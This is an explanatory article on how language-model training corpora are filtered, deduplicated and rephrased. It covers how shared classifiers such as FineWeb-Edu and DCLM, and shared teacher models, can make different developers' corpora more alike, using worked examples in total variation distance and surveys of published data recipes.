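# How shared quality filters and teacher models make language-model training data alike

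## How training corpora are made and what independence means

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents, called its training corpus. Much of that text comes from the web. Some companies run their own crawlers, but many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots collected since 2007, and discard most of it. The remaining text depends on many decisions about which pages count as junk, duplicates or good writing.

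Developers who have never worked together often score pages with the same small classifiers or add synthetic text written by the same few large models. Their corpora may therefore be less independent than their separate origins suggest. If models from two companies learned from much the same text, getting the same answer from both is closer to getting one opinion than two, though users tend to count it as two.

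The *raw source* is the text before any cleaning, such as a web crawl, a collection of PDFs or a library of books. The *filtering recipe* is the full sequence of steps that turns the raw source into a corpus.

### From web page to corpus

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents a complete recipe for making a training corpus. The corpus, FineWeb, comes from researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. It holds 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. To see how the recipe works, we can follow a page on which an amateur astronomer explains why the tide comes in twice a day. The page also has a menu at the top, a cookie notice and a few readers' comments.

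The recipe begins with text extraction. Common Crawl supplies each page as both raw HTML and plain text. The plain text kept too much boilerplate, such as menus, so the Hugging Face team ran trafilatura, an open-source extraction tool, on the HTML instead. Models trained on trafilatura's output scored higher. Extractors differ in what they leave in, so two corpora can contain slightly different versions of the astronomer's page.

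Next come language and rule-based filters. A blocklist removes adult sites, and a small classifier drops any page to which it gives a score below 0.65 for being English. Further rules look at such things as word counts and repetition. The team took these rules, with their original thresholds, from MassiveText, the corpus behind the language model Gopher. About 36 trillion tokens were left at this point. Later in the recipe the team added rules from C4, an older web corpus, and three of its own, which drop a page if

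- 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation,
- 10% or more of its characters sit in duplicated lines, or
- 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together, those three rules removed about 22% of the tokens. An explanation of the tides written in full sentences passes them easily, but a shop's product listing may not.

Developers take many of their filtering rules from earlier corpora. Even a team that tested every step took most of its rules from three of them. It also decided what to keep by training small models and comparing their scores on eight standard benchmarks. Another developer who tunes against the same benchmarks could arrive at similar rules without borrowing any.

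FineWeb uses MinHash for deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical documents. The program cuts each document into overlapping five-word sequences, applies 112 hash functions to them and stores the smallest value from each function. Two documents whose sequences have similarity *s* agree on any given value with probability *s*. The program sorts the 112 values into 14 buckets of eight and calls two documents duplicates if all eight values agree in at least one bucket, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. That probability is 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85. What counts as a duplicate therefore depends on how similar the documents are and on a threshold that FineWeb's developers chose.

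The FineWeb team first deduplicated across all 96 snapshots at once, which left 4 trillion tokens. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that remained was worse than the nine tenths removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Deduplicating each snapshot on its own left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models, so the team chose that method. As a result, a page that Common Crawl visited in thirty snapshots can appear in FineWeb thirty times. The gap between the two totals suggests a great deal of repetition across the archive as a whole, so a developer who picks different months of Common Crawl from a competitor will not necessarily get different text. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) wrote in *CCNet* that monthly snapshots have little content in common, but they gave no figure.

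The step that removes the most text is the quality classifier, a small model that scores every document so that the developer can keep only the high scorers. FineWeb-Edu, the version of FineWeb filtered this way, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. This filter would probably keep the page on tides, since it explains something children learn at school, and remove a family's account of a week at the same beach.

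Some developers then add *rephrasing*, in which a teacher model rewrites existing documents. A teacher model is a language model whose ratings, rewrites or answers become training material for another model. The astronomer's page might enter the corpus as a tidy encyclopaedia entry or a list of questions and answers, written by the model using the astronomer's facts.

### How quality filters developed

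Developers can't directly measure the quality of a trillion words, so they use proxies. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) lists three: hand-written rules, classifiers that separate known good text from bad, and the perplexity that an existing language model assigns to a document. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The lower it is, the more the text resembles the model's training data.

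CCNet, the pipeline that Wenzek and colleagues built at Facebook, scored web pages by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. For each of 48 languages, they trained a simple model on Wikipedia to predict each word from the few before it. They then sorted the pages into thirds by score. Journalism and other well-written text ended up in the top third. Blog comments and specialised forums often fell into the bottom third, even when the text was valid, because their vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's. For that reason, Wenzek and colleagues removed no pages based on the score. A later corpus, CC-100, however, kept only the pages with low perplexity, according to Penedo and colleagues.

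OpenAI used a classifier to filter Common Crawl for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes a logistic regression trained to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl from a *reference set*, the small collection of texts that stands for good writing. The reference set consisted of Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. For each Common Crawl page, the researchers drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 and kept the page if the number exceeded one minus the page's score. A page with score *s* was therefore kept with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹, which is about 42% for a score of 0.9, under 3% for 0.5 and about 0.2% for zero. This deliberately let through a little text unlike the reference set. Filtering and deduplication together reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to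 570 gigabytes.

It is harder to say how much this helped. OpenAI reported lower loss on samples of other text, but *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* objects that OpenAI published no detailed analysis. Others copied the method anyway. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, used a classifier trained with fastText, a simple text-classification tool. The reference set was OpenWebText2, an open counterpart of WebText. *The Pile* applied the same random rule with a milder parameter, 3 instead of 9, and kept 24% of its Common Crawl text, whereas OpenAI's setting would have kept 6%.

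By 2021, Wikipedia and Reddit upvotes had become the standard of good writing for several corpora. This seems to have happened mostly because both were free, large and already available.

Phi-1, a small programming model from Microsoft, introduced a different standard. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes how the developers searched more than 35 million files for code of "textbook quality". GPT-4 rated about 100,000 of the files for their educational value to a student learning basic coding concepts. The developers then trained a random forest, an ordinary statistical classifier, to predict these ratings and used it to score the rest. The paper presents GPT-4 as a way to avoid tedious human annotation, and it worked well for that. But using it also replaced a fixed set of human texts with a language model as the standard of quality. GPT-3.5 wrote additional synthetic text for the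 same corpus.

Some developers, including those of Llama 3 and Phi-3, used the technique on web text but did not publish the data. In 2024, two open releases made similar filtered corpora publicly available.

### The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers

FineWeb-Edu uses an educational-value filter, a quality classifier trained to copy a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 random pages from one FineWeb snapshot from 0 to 5, adding up points for each criterion met. A page earns one point for some basic information relevant to education, another for touching on educational matters even in a disorganised way, a third for introducing key concepts of a school curriculum, and so on up to a fifth for being outstanding teaching material. The prompt refers to primary and grade school throughout because the team did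 not want the model to favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

Running a 70-billion-parameter model over 15 trillion tokens would have cost far too much, so the team trained a much smaller model to imitate its ratings. They took an existing embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and left it unchanged. They then fitted a linear regression on top with 410,000 of the ratings and kept the other 50,000 for testing. The classifier rounds its output to a whole number, and FineWeb-Edu contains the pages that score 3 or more. At that threshold the classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 82%. Because the test treats Llama 3's ratings as the truth, this score measures agreement with Llama 3, not whether a human teacher would agree with either model. The title of *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026)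 raises the question of whether such filters reward educational content or merely an encyclopaedic style.

The other classifier comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that gave researchers a common pool of web text and a contest over how best to filter it. Its own corpus is known as DCLM. Like FineWeb, DCLM went through extraction, rules and deduplication before the classifier, but its classifier is a fastText model trained, like GPT-3's, to separate a reference set from ordinary web pages. The reference set is the new part. The team wanted instructions or questions with answers, on a wide range of topics, and combined two sources. One was ELI5 ("explain like I'm five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations; the team joined each post to its highest-voted answer. The other was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses. Its compiler published it as synthetic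 data, and practitioners generally attribute most of it to GPT-4. In the team's comparisons, this mixture produced better models than reference sets like GPT-3's.

Both filters therefore depend on a teacher model's output, even before anyone adds synthetic documents to the corpus. In FineWeb-Edu, the classifier learns its preferences directly from the teacher's ratings. In DCLM, the teacher's prose is part of the reference set, and a web page scores well if its words resemble that prose or the Reddit answers beside it. In both cases the teacher influences which human-written pages stay in the corpus, but the filter adds no model-written text. The two teachers are different models used in different ways, so there is no reason to assume that the filters keep similar pages. The case for dependence is stronger for developers who use the same filter.

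Developers have good reasons to reuse an existing filtered corpus. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, against some 80,000 for the experiments behind the rest of the recipe. That seems practical for a well-funded team, although *Rethinking KenLM* (2024) calls classifiers built on pre-trained embedding models impractical for large web corpora because of the computing they need. A developer who downloads the finished corpus doesn't have to repeat either step. The filtering also improves benchmark scores. In a test with small models, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. *SciLitLLM* (2024) reuses even FineWeb-Edu's prompt, applying it almost word for word to textbooks.

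Developers could have chosen other quality criteria. *TBDFiltering* (2026) uses a rating prompt that gives grammar and clarity the same weight as informational content, and that counts a plain statement that a sandwich needs bread as valuable. A corpus filtered that way would presumably keep more text about everyday subjects, such as a family at the beach.

### Three meanings of independence

Calling two corpora independent can mean that they share no more documents than chance would predict, that their texts are distributed differently, or that models trained on them behave differently and make different errors. Two corpora can be independent in one of these senses but not another, and each sense needs its own baseline.

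**Shared documents.** Suppose two developers filter the same pool of pages, and one keeps a fraction *a* and the other a fraction *b*. If the selections are independent, meaning that neither gives any information about the other, a fraction *ab* of the pool ends up in both corpora, and a fraction *b* of the first corpus also appears in the second. If both developers keep 10%, independence predicts that 10% of each corpus also appears in the other. An overlap of 30% would mean the corpora share three times as many pages as expected by chance, and an overlap of 5% would mean the filters tend to select different pages. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without both keep rates.

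Overlap also depends on the pool it is measured against. Suppose half the pool is spam that any sensible filter removes, and each developer randomly selects a tenth of the whole pool, all from the clean half. The expected overlap is then 20%, double what it would be if they drew from the whole pool, although the developers share only the decision to remove spam. Relative to the clean half, their choices are independent. The figure also depends on how similar two documents must be to count as the same, and FineWeb's threshold of roughly 75% is one option.

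Each corpus can be treated as a sample from a probability distribution over texts, and two corpora have **similar distributions** when the distance between those distributions is small. The usual measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no texts in common. It also limits *distinguishability*, the accuracy with which a classifier identifies which corpus a text came from. With equal numbers of texts from each corpus, the best possible accuracy is one half plus half the distance, so a classifier that is right 75% of the time shows that the distance is at least 0.5. The classifier may be relying on something trivial, such as line breaks left by one corpus's text extractor.

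"Independence" is a slightly awkward word here, because two samples from the same distribution can be statistically independent, whereas for corpora the question is whether processing made them more alike. When two corpora come from different raw sources, it is natural to call them independent if filtering leaves them at least as far apart as the sources were. This test fails when both developers start from the same crawl, because the initial distance is zero and no filter can reduce it. Their corpora must then be compared with corpora whose developers had no filter in common.

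If two models each answer 20% of questions wrongly and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 4% of the questions. A higher figure indicates *correlated errors*, meaning that the models fail together more often than their separate error rates predict. Differences in question difficulty can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the questions are so easy that neither model ever fails, and each model independently fails on 40% of the rest. Both will then be wrong on 8% of the whole set. Independence is therefore more usefully defined among questions of equal difficulty, where one model's failure should not make the other's more or less likely. Even clearly correlated errors among such questions would not by themselves show that the training corpora are responsible, because models can also resemble each other in architecture or in later training.

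Corpora that share many documents must have similar distributions, but low overlap does not mean that their distributions differ. If two corpora of equal size have 60% of their documents in common, the distance between them cannot exceed 0.4, because only the remaining documents can differ. Shuffling a corpus and cutting it in half, however, produces two corpora with practically the same distribution and no documents in common, apart from any duplicates. Penedo and colleagues relied on this when they trained two models on different random subsets of each version of their data and averaged the scores, treating both as measurements of one corpus.

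Models trained on corpora with different distributions can still make the same errors. For example, one corpus might contain encyclopaedic prose and another questions and answers, both filtered so strictly that hardly any informal speech remains. A classifier would tell the two corpora apart almost perfectly, but models trained on them could still fail on the same blog comments.

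## When the same processing makes different sources alike, in theory

If two developers process different raw sources in exactly the same way, their corpora may or may not end up more alike than the sources were. A shared filter or shared deduplication can bring two sources closer together or move them further apart. But rewriting by a shared teacher model, with the same prompt and settings, can never increase the distance between them.

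Distance here means total variation distance. It can be computed over individual texts or over broad kinds of text, such as lessons and forum posts. Grouping texts into kinds can hide differences but can't create any, so the distance over kinds is never larger than the distance over texts. Counting by kind keeps the arithmetic of an invented example short, but it treats all lessons as interchangeable.

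### Selection

A filter that judges each document on its own keeps some set *S* of possible texts. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of text *x* in the raw source, and *p*(*S*) the share of the source that passes. The filtered corpus then has the distribution

*p*ₛ(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *p*(*S*) for texts in *S*, and 0 for all others.

*The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), an Apple analysis of quality classifiers, expresses the effect of such a classifier in the same form. Several filters in a row amount to one filter whose *S* contains only the texts that pass all of them.

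Now put a second source, with distribution *q*, through the same filter. For any text that survives,

*p*ₛ(*x*) / *q*ₛ(*x*) = [*q*(*S*) / *p*(*S*)] × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)].

The factor in the first bracket is the same for every text. Suppose the ratio of pages on tides to pages on volcanoes is twice as high in source A as in source B. If all these pages pass the filter, the ratio is still twice as high in A after filtering. The filter doesn't change the texts it keeps, so any convergence must come from the texts it removes.

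In an invented example, source A is 60% shopping pages, 30% forum posts and 10% lessons. Source B has the same forum posts and lessons, but news instead of shopping pages. The distance between them is 0.60. Both developers apply an educational-value filter that passes 80% of lessons and very little else.

| Kind of page | Pass rate | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
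| Shopping | 1% | 60% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| News | 2% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 11.2% |
| Forum | 5% | 30% | 14.9% | 30% | 14.0% |
| Lessons | 80% | 10% | 79.2% | 10% | 74.8% |

The distance falls from 0.60 to about 0.11, because shopping and news accounted for the whole difference between the sources and the filter removed nearly all of both. However, 0.11 is the distance between the two mixtures of kinds, not between the texts themselves. If A and B took their lessons and forum posts from different websites, they might have no texts in common. The distance over texts would then be 1 both before and after filtering, because a filter can't make two sources share texts they didn't already share. The corpora would still have become alike in subject matter and perhaps in tone.

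The same filter can also make sources less alike. If sources A and B are both 90% spam, with the same spam in each, and the rest is medicine in A and physics in B, the distance between them is only 0.10. A filter that removes the spam leaves one developer with a medical corpus and the other with a physics corpus, and the distance rises to 1.

A shared filter can increase the distance between two sources by at most a factor of 1/*m*, where *m* is the larger of the two pass shares. To see why, let A be the source with the larger share, so that *p*(*S*) = *m*. Since *q*(*S*) is no larger than *m*, *q*ₛ(*x*) is at least *q*(*x*)/*m*. Therefore *p*ₛ(*x*) − *q*ₛ(*x*) is at most (*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*))/*m* for every surviving text. Total variation distance is the sum of the positive differences, so adding these up gives the bound.

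The spam example reaches this limit exactly, since 0.10 divided by 0.10 is 1. A filter that keeps 90% of both sources can increase the distance by a ninth at most. One that keeps 9%, about as much as FineWeb-Edu keeps of FineWeb, could increase a small distance elevenfold. Strict filters can therefore increase or decrease the distance the most.

Philosophers have studied the same arithmetic as a question about belief. Someone who learns that an event has happened gives zero probability to every possibility the event rules out and rescales the rest, as a filter does to a raw source. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, shows that two rational people who learn the same fact can end up further apart in their beliefs. In one example with four possible outcomes, the distance between their beliefs rises from 7/24 to 1/3. In another, the distance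 stays at 1/3, but their probabilities for one event move from 5/12 and 7/12 to 1/3 and 2/3. Similarly, the same filter can widen the gap between two corpora's shares of a single subject while the overall distance between the corpora stays the same. Nielsen and Stewart looked for a simple rule for when the overall distance grows, but found none that suited their purposes and left the problem open.

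A kind of text gains share when its pass rate is above the average for its corpus. The kind with the highest pass rate therefore gains in both corpora, and the kind with the lowest loses in both. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) proves the corresponding result for beliefs, and adds that Bayesian updating only mildly constrains what happens between those extremes. Similarly, a kind of text with a pass rate between the extremes can gain in one corpus and lose in the other. For example, a kind with a 10% pass rate gains in a corpus whose average is 5% and loses in one whose average is 20%.

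These results suggest that corpora put through the same filter should all contain more of whatever that filter passes most readily, wherever they came from. But the surviving pages should be exactly as easy to tell apart as they were in the raw sources. If they are harder to tell apart, some other step must be responsible, such as a text extractor that gives all pages the same layout.

### Reused and retrained classifiers

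All of this assumes that both developers keep the same set *S*. They do if they reuse a released classifier with the same absolute threshold, such as FineWeb-Edu's cut-off score of 3. *Primus* (2025), a collection of cybersecurity training data, also used an absolute threshold, keeping the FineWeb pages that scored above 0.003 on a cybersecurity classifier.

Another common method is to keep the top *k*% of documents. Nait Saada and colleagues, for example, score a sample of the raw source to estimate the distribution of scores, then set the threshold so that the chosen fraction passes. Because the threshold depends on the source, two developers can use the same classifier and still keep different sets. A page in the top 10% of a poor crawl might not reach the top 10% of a library of textbooks.

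Retraining the classifier changes how it ranks documents as well as the threshold. A classifier trained to separate a reference set from a raw source ranks documents by how much more likely they are in the reference set than in the raw source, so its ranking depends on both. If two kinds of text are equally good, the one that is more common in the raw source ranks lower.

Suppose two developers use the same reference set, half lessons and half encyclopaedia entries. Source A is 20% lessons, 5% entries and 75% shopping pages. Source B is 5% lessons, 20% entries and 75% shopping pages, so the distance between the sources is 0.15. In A, entries are ten times rarer than in the reference set, and lessons only two and a half times rarer. A perfect classifier trained against A therefore ranks entries above lessons, while one trained against B does the reverse.

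| Classifier | Rule | Corpus from A | Corpus from B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's, reused by B | Threshold that passes lessons and entries | 80% lessons, 20% entries | 20% lessons, 80% entries | 0.60 |
| A's, reused by B | Top 10% | 50% lessons, 50% entries | All entries | 0.50 |
| A's, reused by B | Top 5% | All entries | All entries | 0 |
| Each developer trains one | Top 5% | All entries | All lessons | 1 |

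With a 5% cut, the corpora have the same mixture of kinds if the developers share a classifier. If each developer trains its own classifier using the same reference set, the corpora have nothing in common. A shared reference set is therefore weaker evidence of dependence than a shared classifier. The example is extreme, since two large web crawls probably differ much less than A and B do, and classifiers trained against them might rank pages in nearly the same order.

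Retraining can also have the opposite effect. Nait Saada and colleagues contrast the hard cut with importance sampling, which tries to draw documents from the raw source so that the result follows the reference set's distribution. Developer A would pick entries with four times the probability of lessons, developer B would do the reverse, and both would end up with half of each. This works only because each developer corrects for their own source. Done perfectly, importance sampling gives any two developers with the same reference set the same distribution, as long as each raw source contains everything in the reference set.

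Pages that both raw sources contain would show which of these arrangements two developers used:

- If they share a classifier and an absolute threshold, they make the same decision on every such page, provided their extractors produced the same text.
- If they share a classifier but each keeps the top *k*%, their decisions can differ in one direction only. The developer with the lower threshold keeps everything that the other keeps, and some more.
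- If each trained a classifier, each may keep pages that the other removes.

### Deduplication

A quality classifier can assess each page on its own, but deduplication has to compare pages across the pool to find copies. The formula for selection therefore doesn't apply to deduplication.

Deduplication removes information about how often each text occurs in a source. Suppose source A contains a hundred copies of one text and one copy of another, and source B contains one copy of the first and a hundred of the second. The distance between the sources is 99/101, or about 0.98. After each developer removes the duplicates, both corpora contain one copy of each text, and the distance is 0.

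More generally, suppose that deduplication leaves *a* distinct texts in one corpus and *b* in the other, and that *c* texts appear in both. If every text counts equally, the distance is 1 − *c*/max(*a*, *b*). It no longer depends on how often each text occurred in the raw sources.

Deduplication can also make two sources less alike. Suppose each source has 900 copies of the same cookie notice and 100 texts that the other source lacks. The distance is 0.10, since nine tenths of each source is identical. After deduplication, each source has 101 texts, only one of which appears in both, and the distance is 0.99. The cookie notice plays the same role as the spam did earlier.

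In practice, the size of the effect depends on how much of the pool a developer deduplicates at once. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes removing exact copies from 104 Common Crawl snapshots in two passes. The first pass kept one copy per snapshot and removed 24% of the documents. The second pass worked across all snapshots and removed 43% of what was left. A developer who stops after the first pass, as FineWeb's did, keeps a good deal of information about frequency, because a page still appears once for each snapshot that contained it.

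*Primus* illustrates how much repetition can remain. Its developers took 1.21 billion tokens from FineWeb that scored above 0.9 on their cybersecurity classifier, and deduplication reduced them to 0.23 billion. Repetition also remains when a pool is split into pieces and each piece is deduplicated separately. The *DataComp-LM* team rebuilt an open web corpus called RefinedWeb, deduplicated it in 16 pieces, and found that a single pass over the whole would have removed another 45% of the documents.

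Some developers deliberately restore frequency after deduplication. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, deduplicates each language as a whole and keeps one document from each cluster of near-duplicates. Its developers also record each cluster's size and later use the sizes to decide which documents to repeat. This step, which they call rehydration, improved their models even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little. If two developers restored the full counts in the example with a hundred copies, the distance would return to 0.98. Rehydration in *FineWeb2* restores the counts only partly, so it would presumably restore only part of the difference.

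Deduplicating one developer's corpus does not remove texts that another developer also has. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes a similar problem within a single open corpus assembled from several collections. Deduplicating each collection separately leaves the overlap between them, and only a pass over all of them together removes it. No company can run such a pass over a competitor's unpublished corpus, so an article in both companies' raw sources will normally appear once in each corpus.

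Exact deduplication should therefore not change the number of distinct texts that two corpora share, but it may greatly change any measure that counts copies. If several near-duplicate versions of an article exist, however, one developer may keep the version with a byline and the other the version without it, and a search for exact matches will then find nothing in common.

Deduplication tools also define duplicates differently. *DataComp-LM* used a Bloom filter, a compact record of which word sequences have already occurred, to deduplicate some of its pools. A later check with MinHash still found many near-duplicates in those pools. A measurement of overlap should therefore apply one definition to both corpora, even if their developers used different ones.

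### Rewriting and generation by a shared teacher

Rephrasing changes the texts themselves. With a fixed prompt and fixed settings, a teacher model turns a document *x* into a new text *y* with some probability *K*(*y*|*x*). If the raw source has distribution *p*, the rewritten corpus has the distribution

*p*′(*y*) = Σₓ *p*(*x*) *K*(*y*|*x*).

Information theorists call *K* a channel. The *data-processing inequality* states that sending two distributions through the same channel cannot increase the distance between them. For total variation distance, the proof takes two steps. For any output *y*,

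|*p*′(*y*) − *q*′(*y*)| ≤ Σₓ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)| *K*(*y*|*x*),

because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Now add up both sides over every possible *y*. For each document *x*, the probabilities *K*(*y*|*x*) add up to 1, since the teacher always writes something. The right-hand side becomes Σₓ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|, which is twice the old distance, and the left-hand side is twice the new one.

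Filters can break this rule because they remove pages from the data. If a filter left good pages unchanged and replaced bad pages with blank ones, the inequality would hold as long as the blanks were counted. In the spam example, both corpora would be 90% blank, and the distance between them would still be 0.10. The distance rises to 1 only when the developers discard the blanks and rescale the proportions of the remaining pages. For the same reason, the guarantee no longer holds if a developer filters the teacher's output and discards the poor rewrites.

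Rewriting can bring two sources closer together, by an amount that depends on how closely the teacher follows its source text. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey the relevant mathematics. For total variation distance, they use Dobrushin's coefficient, the largest distance between a channel's output distributions for any two inputs. The distance between two distributions after the channel is at most the coefficient times the distance before it. For example, a channel that flips a single bit with probability 10% has a coefficient of 0.8, so it reduces every distance by at least a fifth. If the probability is 50%, the coefficient is 0 and the output does not depend on the input.

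A competent teacher will never turn a page on medicine and a page on physics into the same text, so its coefficient is 1 and the bound guarantees no reduction. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) notes that the coefficient often equals 1, and instead studies functions that measure how much a channel contracts a particular collection of inputs.

Even with a coefficient of 1, rewriting can make two particular sources much more alike. Suppose source A consists of forum posts, half on medicine and half on physics, and source B consists of lecture notes, 70% on medicine and 30% on physics. The sources have no kind of document in common, so the distance between them is 1. Both developers then have the same teacher rewrite everything as encyclopaedia entries. If no trace of the original format remains, the corpora differ only in their proportions of medicine and physics, and the distance falls to 0.20. A real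 teacher would probably keep some of the lecture notes' detail and the forum's chattiness, so the actual distance would be larger.

The developers also need to use the same prompt. If they start from identical sources, but one asks the teacher for encyclopaedia entries and the other asks for dialogues, the distance between their data could go from 0 to 1. So we can't conclude that rephrasing has made two companies' data more alike just because they use the same teacher.

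Some synthetic text has no source document. The developer gives the teacher only an instruction, such as a request for a short lesson on some topic. The inequality then applies to the prompts instead of the raw source, so the two sets of outputs can be no further apart than the two sets of prompts. If prompts and settings match, both developers draw from exactly the same distribution, and combining their text may double the amount but leaves the effective number of independent sources at one.

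If a share λ of each of two corpora is such text, drawn from the same synthetic distribution, the distance between the corpora is 1 − λ times the distance between their remaining parts. Two corpora whose human-written parts are 0.60 apart would be 0.42 apart if both were 30% synthetic. When the shares differ, the synthetic text can make the corpora less alike. Two otherwise identical corpora could end up as much as 0.30 apart if 30% of only one was synthetic.

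Long texts sampled separately from a model are seldom identical word for word, so counting shared documents would probably miss most of the likeness that a shared teacher creates. A better measure is how well a classifier can tell the sources apart. Even the best possible classifier could do no better than chance on text generated from matching prompts, and no better on rewritten text than on the originals. A trained classifier may fall well short of the best possible one, and its accuracy could even rise after rewriting if the teacher removes clutter that had obscured the differences between sources. A rise in accuracy therefore wouldn't refute the inequality, but it would be a reason to check whether the prompts matched and whether either developer had filtered the results.

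## Which filters and teacher models published recipes share

These results matter only if developers share filters and teachers. Enough developers publish their recipes to check this. Several of the best-documented recipes since 2024 start from Common Crawl and use the DCLM classifier, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, or a copy of the FineWeb-Edu classifier that uses ratings from a different language model. The teacher models that generate synthetic text vary more than the filters do.

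### Borrowed quality classifiers

The simplest way to borrow a filter is to download the corpus it produced. Hugging Face did this for SmolLM2, a small language model trained on 11 trillion tokens (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025). The team first trained test models on 350 billion tokens each of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on academic tests such as MMLU, and those trained on DCLM scored higher on tests of common sense. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM kept most of both advantages, so the team used it for SmolLM2's English web text. They combined the two because the filters select different things, which is also a reason not to treat them as interchangeable.

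The same team applied the educational-value method to mathematics and code. For mathematics, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rated web pages, and the team used a small classifier trained on those ratings to find websites with at least ten good pages. The team then collected 7.1 billion pages, mostly from those sites, and filtered them with a second classifier trained on Llama's ratings. For code, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated files in 15 programming languages, and the resulting filters reduced about 450 billion tokens to 125 billion. Filters based on ratings from Meta's models therefore selected a large part of the prose, mathematics and code in a single training run.

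Gensyn, a company that builds tools for verifiable training, relied even more heavily on other groups' filters. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) took two thirds of their tokens from DCLM and 13% from FineWeb-Edu, and trained no quality classifier of their own.

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) describe an NVIDIA corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens made from 99 Common Crawl snapshots. They objected that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM both discard around 90% of the text, which leaves too few distinct pages for a long training run. To find more good pages, they used three classifiers. One was DCLM's, unchanged. They trained the other two using FineWeb-Edu's method and the same 460,000 pages, but with new ratings, from Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B for one classifier and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-340B for the other.

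Each classifier ranks all the documents and sorts them into 20 buckets of about 5% each. A document then goes into the highest bucket that any of the three classifiers gives it. The combined top bucket would contain 5% of the documents if the three classifiers' top buckets were identical, and 15% if they didn't overlap at all. It contains 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests a good deal of disagreement, though the comparison is rough because documents differ in length. Under this rule, the borrowed DCLM classifier can bring a page into the top bucket but can't keep out a page that either of the others puts there.

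Su and colleagues left FineWeb-Edu's own classifier out of this set for a legal reason. They explain in a footnote that it had been trained on Llama 3's ratings. Meta's licence for Llama 3 barred developers from using the model's output to improve other language models, apart from Llama's own derivatives. NVIDIA still relied on language models to judge quality. It replaced Llama 3 as the rater but kept nearly everything else, including the pages to be rated. It also kept the DCLM classifier, whose reference set probably owes much to GPT-4.

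Llama 3's ratings still influenced the corpus indirectly, in a way that a list of the classifiers in the finished recipe would not show. To choose a text extractor, Su and colleagues counted how many tokens the FineWeb-Edu classifier would score at 3 or more. On 13 snapshots, trafilatura yielded 80 billion such tokens and jusText yielded 104 billion. Dropping the usual hand-written rules raised jusText's count to 127 billion. They therefore chose jusText and stopped applying the rules to high-quality text, after training models to check that this did no harm.

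IBM began a step further along. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, started from FineWeb, so their corpus inherits its text extraction, its rules and its first round of deduplication. They then removed repeated passages and scored the remaining documents with several filters, including two fastText classifiers. The first is DCLM's. For the second they assembled 200,000 examples of good text:

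- 190,000 came from Cosmopedia, an open collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by Mixtral 8x7B.
- 10,000 were FineWeb pages to which Mixtral 8x22B had given at least 4 out of 5 for educational quality, in answer to a prompt much like FineWeb-Edu's.

A language model wrote 95% of this reference set and selected the rest. GneissWeb's developers did not have a teacher model write any of the corpus itself. IBM also set its thresholds loosely, keeping about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, whereas another corpus that uses the same DCLM classifier keeps about a tenth of its source.

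In *CCI3.0-HQ*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also applied the FineWeb-Edu method to Chinese text. They had Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct score 145,000 web samples, again with a prompt similar to FineWeb-Edu's. They followed the rest of the method too, including the cut-off score of 3, and ended up with 500 gigabytes of text. Their training settings also match NVIDIA's: 20 passes over the ratings, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a frozen embedding model.

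The original classifier found only 2% of the good documents in their Chinese test set, so they could hardly have used it. They also tried DCLM's method, for which they translated OpenHermes 2.5 into Chinese. Small models trained on the documents it selected averaged 30.5% on two Chinese exams, compared with 32.9% for the FineWeb-Edu method. The difference on English tests was slight. Both candidate methods for the Chinese corpus were therefore the leading English ones, although its raw text came from Chinese news, social media and blogs.

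All these raters judge pages on nearly the same question, and their ratings may be similar. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Qwen2's ratings by hand and with GPT-4 and found more than 80% agreement. But if agreement means the same yes-or-no rating, two raters that each approved a random tenth of the pages would also agree on 82% of them. Without knowing how often each rater approves a page, we can't tell how much of the agreement is due to a shared standard.

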